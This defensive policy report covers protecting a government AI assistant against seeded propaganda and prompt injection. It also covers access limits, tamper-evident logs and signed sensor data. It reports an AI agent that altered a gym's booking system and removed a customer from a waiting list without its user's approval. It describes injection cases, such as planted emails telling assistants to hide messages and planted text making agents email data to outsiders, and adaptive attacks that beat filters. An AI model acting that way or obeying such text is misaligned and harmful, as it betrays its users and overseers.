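The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, concluded that the articles were intended for AI systems.

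Leaked plans from another Russian operation make that aim explicit. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. One proposal was for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with Russia-friendly claims in its most-read pages. A plan for Germany mentioned 200,000 web pages and set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month. A contractor has reasons to exaggerate in such documents, and the results in Armenia were poor. A hosting company suspended three Wikipedia-style sites, and the prime minister, whom Russian operators had targeted with false stories, won re-election decisively.

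Seeding the web with false content is cheap enough for ordinary businesses. In an investigation by Chinese state television, researchers flooded the web with reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker, and chatbots were recommending it within hours. Such services cost about $520 to $4,765 for three months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*.

Whether seeding works on political subjects is disputed. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33 per cent of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also argued that it had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had not separated answers that repeated a claim from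 answers that flagged it as disinformation.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a test in which four chatbots were asked 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came in response to narrow questions about details that no mainstream outlet had covered. The paper attributes the errors to such data voids, subjects on which good sources are scarce and a search returns whatever exists. The test was small and took place on a single day in April 2025, but a much larger one, reported in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), similarly found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits had suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

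Other audits from 2026 are less reassuring. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation, and that about one in six supported or amplified those claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that, on thinly covered topics, two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of answers.

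These figures differ mainly because the auditors asked different questions. GDI sought out data voids, and it counted contested claims as well as false ones. The low figures are probably the better guide for most people asking about the war in Ukraine. A foreign ministry should pay more attention to the high ones, because an explosion at a bridge at 02:40 is a data void for its first few hours. No reporter is there, and whoever publishes first supplies the only account on the web. But the ministry has its own sensors and cables, which public chatbots lack, so its assistant need not depend on that account.

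The language of a question also affects which sources an assistant uses. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6 per cent of the answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent of those in English and 4.0 per cent of those in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the vote, so the researchers mostly blamed how the assistants choose sources. If the ministry's assistant searches for news of the bridge only in the northern side's language, most of what it finds may give the northern side's version.

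### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

Developers train models to put standing instructions first and the user's request second, and to obey nothing that appears in a retrieved document. A public contest suggests that this training makes a large difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To win, an attacker usually had to make the model do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Making a model leave the bridge out of the minister's briefing would be the same kind of attack.

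Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker rarely could. However, they could not follow up on the model's reply. Attacks that worked against Opus 4.5 also worked against each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. An adversary who does not know which model the ministry uses could therefore prepare attacks on the most resistant one and expect many of them to work on the ministry's model.

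These models are now about a year old. The organisers have repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, *INFUSE* (2026) reported that 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average across a wide range of models, many of them old or small. Newer models do much better on standard tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attack success rates of 36.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. They warn against reading the zero as immunity, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and GPT-5.5 may resist only those.

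That warning rests on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences with attacks adjusted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks used automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people, and they beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. For one model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent on the fixed test to 96 per cent. For two defences that reword the prompt, by marking outside text or by repeating the user's request after it, the rate rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent.

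Filters, separate models that screen text before the main model acts on it, did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested let through more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many real ones. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) later reported a smaller but similar gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks. A filter called DataFilter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 50.5 to 12.8 per cent, but that of adaptive attacks only from 33.3 to 25.2 per cent.

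The ministry should still use a well-trained model and a filter, since they are cheap and stop careless attackers. But a low failure rate is not enough when an adversary can keep trying. Suppose the two together reduce the chance that any one planted item succeeds to 0.1 per cent, five times better than the best result in the contest. Over a month, an adversary plants 500 items among the 60,000 that the assistant processes. Each item fails with probability 0.999, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 61 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

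1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent.

This assumes that the items are independent, meaning that whether one succeeds does not affect the chances of the others. Five hundred copies of the same text would not be independent. If the model always treated them alike, they would all succeed or all fail together, and the chance of any success would be only 0.1 per cent. At the other extreme, if the adversary varied the items so that no two could succeed in the same month, the chance of at least one success would be 500 × 0.001, or 50 per cent, which is the most these numbers allow.

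The calculation also assumes that the adversary does not learn which texts work. An adversary with access to the same model can test thousands of texts in private and plant only the best. If that raises each item's chance of success to 10 per cent, seven independent items give a 52 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Most models a ministry might buy are also on sale to everyone else, so the ministry should plan for this case.

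### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A stronger defence limits what planted text can do when it fools a model, as it sometimes will. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, applies this principle with two models and a small program.

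Suppose an officer asks the assistant to summarise last night's reports from the bridge and email the summary to the adviser named in the latest cable. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model sees the officer's request and a list of available tools, but none of the reports. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised, finds the address in the cable and sends the email.
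2. A second, quarantined model reads the reports and the cable. It can return text, such as a summary or an address, but it cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the data against the ministry's rules.

A hidden line in one of the reports might tell the assistant to send a copy to an outside address. Nothing would happen, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. A hidden line in the cable is more dangerous, since it might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of the adviser's. The interpreter has a record that the address came from an untrusted document, and if the rules allow emails only to trusted recipients, it stops and asks the officer. This works as long as the interpreter doesn't ask too often. Willison worries that people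 who constantly have to approve actions will start saying yes to everything.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which a coordinating agent passes work to several specialised ones. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. The remaining successes all happened when one agent passed planted text to another as part of an instruction. In one demonstration, they asked such a system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A line planted in the database ended up in the messaging agent's instructions, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. When the agents sent instructions and outside data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

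The tests used a fixed set of attacks, as did the tests that Nasr and colleagues criticise. This matters less for CaMeL, which does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Even a cleverer text cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the attacker's text.

The design makes an assistant less useful, though estimates of how much vary widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on a set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They had switched off the rules about where data may go, so these figures leave out part of the loss. With the rules on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The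 Same Zero* (2026) reports that a defence which restricts an agent's tools reduced successful attacks to zero and completed tasks from 86.6 to 25 per cent. Because an assistant that does very little is easy to secure, a ministry comparing products should ask for both the attack success rate and the task completion rate, measured on its own kind of work.

CaMeL has a more basic limit for an assistant that mainly writes summaries, because it controls the assistant's actions and the harm is in the text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that the design does not inspect the final output, so planted text can reach the reader through a summary. The white-letter line about the bridge can do harm without triggering any tool, by making the quarantined model write a misleading paragraph.

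The ministry can contain that damage by giving the quarantined model one item at a time and having it fill in a form with the date, the place, the type of attack, who is making the accusation and how they claim to know. Ordinary software would then sort the forms and list every incident. An article with a hidden instruction could corrupt its own form, but the sensor's record of the three explosions would still be listed. The form for the false article about the southern troops, however, would be filled in correctly, because it records what the article claims.

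### Limits on sources

The simplest defence against such articles is to block the assistant's access to the sites that publish them. A ministry cannot rely on its supplier to do this. The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users their content, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

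A blocklist of sites that the assistant may not use works for retrieval, because the software can drop those sites' pages just before the model answers. It cannot remove what a model learned in training, and seeded pages are reaching training data too. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, rose from 37 to about 40,000 in a year. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers therefore excluded the Pravda network's sites before training.

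Blocklists are always somewhat out of date because an operation can have new sites running before most list-keepers notice. GDI therefore proposes a list that changes continually. An allowlist names the only sources the assistant may use, perhaps 300 news outlets along with the ministry's cables and sensors. This excludes unknown sites, but also the village newspaper whose editor heard the explosions. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant treat unlisted sources as a reason to look for confirmation, but never as the only support for a statement in the briefing.

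An allowlist also fails when an approved outlet repeats a false story. The Cipher Brief describes how Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, spreads its stories. It starts with a fake witness, often in an AI-generated video. Small blogs and Telegram channels spread the story in several languages, then less careful Western outlets repeat it without giving its origin. An AI system that finds the story in all these places may present it as generally accepted. Lawfare has described the same effect.

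### When ten outlets are one source

The number of outlets carrying a story is poor evidence that it is true. Suppose that, before seeing any reports, the ministry puts the chance that northern forces shelled the bridge at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. A certain kind of outlet would report the shelling 80 per cent of the time if it had happened and 10 per cent of the time if it had not. A report from one such outlet is therefore eight times as likely if the story is true, so the odds rise to 8 to 4, or 67 per cent. If a second such outlet confirms the story through its own reporter, the odds rise eightfold again, to 64 to 4, or 94 per cent. Ten outlets, each with its own reporter, would make the shelling practically certain.

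Now suppose the other nine outlets copied the first without checking. Once the first story was out, they would have printed theirs whether or not anyone had shelled the bridge. Their reports are equally likely in both cases, so each multiplies the odds by one. The probability stays at 67 per cent, and the ten outlets count as one source.

Software can find many copies by comparing publication times, wording, photographs and the original source each article cites, and it should count each group of copies as one report. But an adversary can use AI to rewrite a story many ways, so different wording does not prove that two outlets worked independently. It is safer to assume that reports share an origin until one includes evidence of first-hand access to the event, such as a named reporter at the scene or a new photograph that investigators can match to the place.

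For the most serious claims, the ministry should require two observations of different kinds, at least one from equipment or people that neither side in the conflict controls. A loudspeaker can fool the sensor at the bridge, even if the sensor signs its reports, but satellite photographs would show no craters. News articles that repeat the ministry's own statements should not count as evidence.

This rule will sometimes exclude true reports, because on a cloudy night the sensor may be the only source for a real attack. If the assistant left out everything with a single source, an adversary could hide an attack by jamming one more instrument. The briefing should therefore include the incident and label it: "One sensor recorded three explosions; ten news reports trace back to one Telegram channel; no independent confirmation yet." A minister who has to speak before the clouds clear can then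 at least avoid naming a culprit.

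## Limiting what an intruder can reach and keeping records that can be trusted

Some planted text will get past the model's training and the filters, and some intruders will get past the ministry's passwords. The ministry therefore has to limit what a fooled assistant or a thief with its credentials could do, and keep records good enough to establish what happened. Most of the methods are decades old, but they now have to restrain a program that takes instructions in ordinary language, which anyone can write.

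### Ranking each use by the harm it could do

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend classifying every action an agent might take by its impact, likelihood and reversibility.

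The ministry can turn this into a procedure. For each use, officials write down the worst harm that a wrong or manipulated result could plausibly cause, and whether they could undo it before it mattered. If the harm is slight or easy to reverse, the assistant may act without approval. If it is serious but an officer could catch the error in time, the assistant may prepare the action for the officer to complete. If it is serious and permanent, the assistant gets no access to the tool. The likelihood of an error should count for little, because an adversary will try to cause errors that engineers considered rare.

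| Use | Worst plausible harm | Can the ministry undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and summarise reports | A misleading paragraph | Yes, until someone acts on it | Free |
| Draft a cable | An officer overlooks a false sentence | Yes, until an officer sends it | Free, in a drafts folder |
| Send a cable | A false accusation reaches another government | No | None |
| Fetch a web page | Text from a cable leaks inside the web address | No | None; a separate machine that holds no cables does it |
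| Edit or delete a stored report | Investigators lose evidence | Only from a backup | None |

The ministry has to rank uses, because the same ability can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. If the ministry later sent the summaries straight to peacekeepers who moved troops based on them, nobody would have time to undo a mistake, so summarising would need approval too.

Software also has to enforce the permissions, because a model may not follow its standing instructions. An assistant with no account on the cable network cannot send a cable, even if a prompt injection instructs it to.

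AI agents can take irreversible actions even in trivial tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the removal.

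A strict reading of the six-agency advice would rule out much of what governments already do. The advice limits agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", yet Pentagon staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents, and a ceasefire assistant that handles cables is plainly doing sensitive work. If the assistant cannot send, edit or delete anything, it can do little damage on its own, though the minister may still believe a false summary.

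### The main measures and their costs

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. It guards against the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few rights tricks into using its own rights for them. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent that installs software updates can write anywhere on a company's machines. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence. The ministry's assistant should therefore retrieve only what the person asking could open. Software should check this at every request, because a permission checked only at start-up can remain in force after the reason for it has ended. These limits can also keep relevant information from the assistant. Without access to one partner's cables, it may report that nobody has confirmed the attack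 on the bridge when that partner has.

Separate networks stop an intruder in one system from moving to another. The ministry could collect web articles on one network, keep the model and document store on a second, and send cables from a third. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that agents contact only listed addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway. The ministry's gateway would let articles in and block all outgoing traffic.

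Separation slows people down, and some will look for a way around it. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid AI subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't connect the Pentagon's portal to an inbox. A difference that large strongly tempts people to take work home, where none of these protections apply.

An agent identifies itself to other software with a credential, usually a secret key. If several programs share a key that works for years, anyone who steals it gets lasting access, and the log cannot show which program acted. The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and issue a key only for the task at hand. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call the goal "zero standing privilege", meaning the agent has no access between tasks. The summarising agent might get a read-only key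 at 06:00 that expires at 06:45. Someone who stole it at a random moment during that time could use it for about 22 minutes on average, compared with six months for a key that lasts a year.

Software has to issue such keys because there are too many to issue by hand. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities outnumber human ones in organisations by more than 80 to 1, which for a ministry of 3,000 people would mean over 240,000 machine identities. The issuing software itself becomes an attractive target, and if it fails at 06:00, the briefing isn't produced. Short-lived keys also do little against an intruder who controls the agent, because the intruder receives each new key as it arrives.

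The ministry must also choose who runs the machines. On its own servers it controls the network, the logs and the timing of updates, but it needs staff who can repair a GPU server at any hour, and some developers don't release the weights of their best models. A large supplier has more specialists and can often patch sooner, but its employees, and anyone who breaks into its network, may be able to read the ministry's requests or change the answers. Outsourcing also affects what a government's own staff learn. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that this gives the military less reason to develop the skills to understand the system's risks. The ministry could instead rent the model but keep the document store, credentials and logs in-house, although the text of each request would still pass through the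 supplier's machines.

In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank known flaws by whether the machine faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The deadlines for patching, which means installing a correction for a flaw, are as short as three days, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. A CISA official quoted by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, said CISA decided against a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. Some recent intruders have reached privileged access in under three hours, so the order also requires agencies in certain cases to check whether anyone got in before the patch.

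Patching quickly is also risky, because an update may be faulty or an attacker may have tampered with it. A faulty update to a security product caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost $5.4 billion to $10 billion according to Kurtz and Krawiecka. ASD's ACSC's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises choosing suppliers that test their patches and ship them separately from new features, so that customers can install them automatically at low risk. Security fixes to a model are harder to separate from other changes, because a version that resists a new injection may also describe ceasefire violations differently. The ministry should therefore patch the surrounding software at once but delay the model update until it has been tested.

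Human approval helps only if reviewers have time to check what they approve. If the assistant drafts 12 cables each morning and comparing each one with its sources takes ten minutes, the review takes two hours. An officer who has half an hour can spend two and a half minutes on each cable, which is enough time to correct the spelling but not to compare the cable with its sources. The ministry would have to assign three more officers, draft fewer cables or send them later.

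The numbers are much larger in war. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day in the Iran campaign. If software had proposed all of them, spending half an hour reviewing each would have taken 171 hours a day for one stage, or more than 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point out that a system that ranks the options has shaped the decision before a human sees it, so even a reviewer with enough time may be choosing from a bad list. The ministry can test its own reviewers by adding a few drafts with deliberate errors to the queue, counting how many they catch, and withdrawing any they miss before those drafts are sent.

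### Depending on one supplier

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace a model that its classified systems used. Its contract talks with Anthropic broke down because the company wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and ended up in court with the company. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Maven had moved months earlier.

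Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because any developer can fall behind its rivals. The dispute illustrates another risk, because the break came from a disagreement about terms while Anthropic's models still worked. Government policy can also cause such breaks. According to Mondaq, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, orders an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

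The Pentagon was threatening to blacklist Anthropic by late February, so it took the department more than six months to get this far, even with several other suppliers available. A small ministry should prepare before it has a dispute with its supplier. It can run a second model on the same documents every week, store its instructions and test cases in a form that any model can use, and write a long notice period into the contract. The second model has to pass the same security tests as the first. Michael praised the Pentagon's replacements because users liked the newer ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but neither popularity nor speed helps a model resist planted instructions.

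A second supplier mainly protects availability. It protects integrity less, because it gives intruders another company to attack, and a prompt injection that works on one model often works on others. Both suppliers could also fail at once, so the ministry needs a fallback procedure that uses no model.

### Which official rules are binding

CISA's patching order binds US federal civilian agencies, though not directly their contractors. The logging rules that the White House budget director set in May 2026 also bind those agencies. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires them to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, with accurate timestamps. The rules exempt national security systems, so they do not cover Maven. Agencies must record at least user identities, network addresses, changes of privilege, and files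 opened, altered or destroyed. This minimum list does not mention prompts or model versions, so an agency could comply in full and still be unable to work out why its assistant gave a false answer.

The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 is also law, but its sections on AI security mostly order officials to write rules. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) sets out the main ones:

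- Section 1512 requires a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security that addresses data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Section 1513 requires security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys.
- Section 1532 bans the department from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. Unlike the others, it is a direct prohibition.
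- Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models. Its framework, which must include security requirements, is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).
- Section 6601 tells the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by other states.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the standards under section 1513 will bind contractors once the Pentagon adds them to its procurement rules and its cyber security certification programme. But the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that programme in July 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), so the certification route is uncertain. An older gap is that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note, does not cover systems that only recommend targets. They want it to require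 logs and to make one named person accountable for each engagement that uses such a system.

NSA (2026) encourages organisations to adopt the six-agency guidance on agents but does not require it. That guidance is thorough about what to do but gives almost no quantities, so a ministry that follows it will know that credentials should expire but must decide how soon. The *Key Practices* that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are also voluntary, and they cover agents that break their limits without anyone telling them to. These three agencies treat an action that results from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as an instructed one, so their definition of an incident excludes the ministry's main worries. Their advice on gateways and rapid shutdown would still help.

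NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. As of 20 October 2026, it had posted only an outline of the version for predictive AI, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The versions for language-model assistants and for agents, which the ministry would need, were still proposals.

Britain's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) became the basis for a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Such a standard binds a supplier when a law or contract refers to it, so the ministry could make it binding by naming it in the purchase contract.

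### What to record

Suppose the minister blames the northern side in public, the accusation turns out to be false, and investigators have to reconstruct how it got into the briefing. They would need the following from that morning:

- The model's version, its settings, and the hash codes of its weights, adapters and standing instructions.
- Every retrieved document, with its hash code and the time of retrieval, in the order the model received them, and any that a filter removed.
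- The full prompts, including text that the software added.
- Each tool call, with the agent and credential that made it, the reply, and any refusal.
- The model's answer, and the text that appeared on the minister's screen.
- Each approval: who gave it, which version they saw, how long they had it open and what they changed.

The list has to include the model's answer because the model may not produce it again from the same prompts. A document's hash code is of little use if the store has since overwritten the document, so the ministry should keep every version. Storing 2,000 text items a day at 10 kilobytes each takes only about 7 gigabytes a year, although satellite images need far more.

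The greater drawback is that a complete log collects the ministry's most sensitive material in one place, so the ministry should encrypt the log and let very few people read it. The software around the agents should make the entries, and the agents should have no permission to write to the log. A person should review any request to delete an entry.

### A hash chain with three entries

An administrator can still edit the log, and so can an intruder who has an administrator's password. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry carries a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so every code depends on the whole log up to that point.

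Suppose a log computes each entry's code by adding the entry's number to the previous code, multiplying the sum by 7, and keeping the last three digits. At 06:24 the assistant retrieved report 417. At 06:31 model version 58 wrote the briefing, and at 06:44 officer 36 approved it. The ministry had authorised only version 52, and the insider who installed version 58 now wants to hide it.

| Entry | Original number | Original code | Number after the edit | Code after the edit |
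|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report retrieved | 417 | 919 | 417 | 919 |
| 2. Model version | 58 | 839 | 52 | 797 |
| 3. Approving officer | 36 | 125 | 36 | 831 |

The first code comes from 7 × 417 = 2,919, which leaves 919. The second comes from 7 × (919 + 58) = 6,839, which leaves 839, and the third from 7 × (839 + 36) = 6,125, which leaves 125.

If the insider changes only 58 to 52, anyone who recomputes the second code gets 797 instead of the 839 in the log. If the insider replaces that code as well, the third entry's code is wrong, because it should now be 831. To hide the edit, the insider has to recompute every code from that point to the end, which takes a computer a moment and produces a false log in which every code is consistent.

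A copy of the last code stored somewhere else exposes the edit. If the ministry sent 125 to the national audit office at 06:45, a log that produces 831 for the same three entries cannot be the original. The copy also reveals a deletion at the end of the log. Without the copy, an insider could remove the third entry, and the shorter chain would still pass every check.

The simple rule is too weak for real use because an insider could also change the approving officer from 36 to 78, which would bring the last code back to 125 and frame a colleague. A real log uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log that produces the same code.

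The outside copy protects nothing if the same administrator can change it, so it should be held by someone the administrator cannot give orders to, on a system with different passwords. An audit office can hold the copy without seeing any cables, since it needs only the codes. If the ministry sends a code once an hour, an insider can rewrite anything recorded since the last one, so the ministry should send a code after every briefing and every approval.

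The codes can show that the log has changed but can't restore it, so the ministry also needs full encrypted copies elsewhere. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attack tools that run on AI agents, recommends moving logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA also cautions against letting one analytics system become the only durable record of an event, so that platform shouldn't hold the only copy. The binding US rules are weaker on this point. Vought's memorandum requires regular hashing only at the "advanced" level, which agencies need not reach until about July 2027 on its timetable, and it does not specify that anyone outside the agency should hold the codes.

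A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them. An intruder who controls that software can record version 52 while version 58 is running, and the false entry will get a valid code. The document store, the gateway, the server that loads the weights and the system that issues credentials should therefore each keep their own log, under different administrators. If the assistant's log has version 52 for 06:31 and the server's log has version 58, investigators know which machine to examine first.

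## Authenticating messages and data feeds

A complete log preserves what the ministry received, but the entry for a forged report can look the same as the entry for a real one. The sensor at the bridge sends its reports over a radio link, and anyone nearby with a transmitter can send a message in the same format. Before the assistant uses a message, the ministry's software should verify who sent it, that nobody has changed it, that it is recent, and that the sender is authorized to report that information. A digital signature lets the software verify the sender and detect changes, but it needs separate checks for whether the message is recent and the sender is authorized.

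### Signing one sensor report

When the sensor detects the three explosions at 02:40, the report goes through these steps:

1. The sensor writes the report in a fixed format: sensor 12, message 8,841, 02:40:17, three explosions, estimated position.
2. It computes the report's hash code.
3. A chip inside the sensor combines the code with a private key to make the signature. The key never leaves the chip.
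4. The sensor transmits the report and the signature.
5. The ministry's software looks up sensor 12's public key in its own register. It ignores any key that arrives with the message, because a forger could enclose one too.
6. It hashes the report again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits the new code.
7. It checks the message number, the time, and whether sensor 12 may report this kind of event.

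A toy example shows how RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, works. The owner of the key picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10. Suppose the report's hash code is 6. The sensor raises 6 to the seventh power, which gives 279,936, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 8, as the signature. The ministry cubes 8 to get 512, divides by 22 and gets a remainder of 6, which matches the hash code. If somebody has changed the coordinates and the report now hashes to 9, the signature still gives 6, and the ministry rejects the report.

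Anyone who can factor 22 into 2 and 11 can work out the private key, 7, and forge the sensor's signature. Real RSA keys use numbers with several hundred digits, which take too long to factor.

The register also limits which messages each sender may send. Sensor 12, for example, may report only explosions and vehicles within five kilometres of the bridge. If a message carrying the sensor's valid signature announces that the northern side is leaving the ceasefire, the software should reject it, because a sensor has no authority to announce a government's decisions. Blake, in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, recommends enforcing the expected format and range of values wherever data enters or leaves a system. Blake works for a company that sells equipment for this, but the check is inexpensive. It would stop a report of 4,000 explosions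 in one second, but not a false report of three, which is within the expected range.

### Old messages sent again

An adversary can also deceive the ministry by resending a genuine report, which is called a replay attack. Suppose they record message 8,841 from the radio link and transmit it again a week later, on the morning the two sides meet for talks. The signature is still valid because nobody has changed the message, and the report appears to describe a new attack.

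The message number prevents an adversary from resending an old message. Each sensor raises its number by one with every message, and the ministry's software records the highest number it has accepted from each sensor. If sensor 12 sends a message every ten minutes, its count has passed 9,800 by the following week, so the software rejects a resent copy of message 8,841. The adversary can't raise the number on the copy without invalidating the signature, which covers the number.

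Message numbers alone don't expose a replayed message if the original never arrived. An adversary who jams the ministry's receiver while recording close to the sensor can release message 8,842 hours later, when the ministry still hasn't received a message with that number. The software should therefore compare each message's signed time with its own clock and set aside anything more than, say, five minutes old for an officer to review. Deleting late messages would let an adversary suppress a true report by delaying it for six minutes.

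The regular messages also help detect jamming. If the sensor transmitted only after an explosion, a jammed link would look the same as no explosion. Sending a signed "nothing to report" every ten minutes takes 144 short messages a day, and two missing in a row can trigger an alert.

A report can have a valid signature, the right time and the next number in sequence and still be false. If an intruder has changed the program that counts explosions, the chip signs the false count it receives.

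### Looking after the keys

Stealing a signing key is usually easier than breaking the signature algorithm. In 2023, intruders linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft should have retired it. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's software accepted the forged tokens for government accounts because their signatures were valid and it did not check whether the key was authorized to sign them.

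The ministry's key management can fail at any stage, from manufacture to expiry. If the manufacturer ships all its sensors with the same private key, a thief who extracts it from one can forge readings from all of them. If an insider can edit the register, they can enter their own public key under sensor 12's name, and their forged readings will pass the signature check. To catch this, an engineer should read the public key from the sensor on site, and a colleague should compare it with the register. If a key expires on a Saturday and a briefing is due on Sunday, someone may switch off the signature check and forget to switch it back on.

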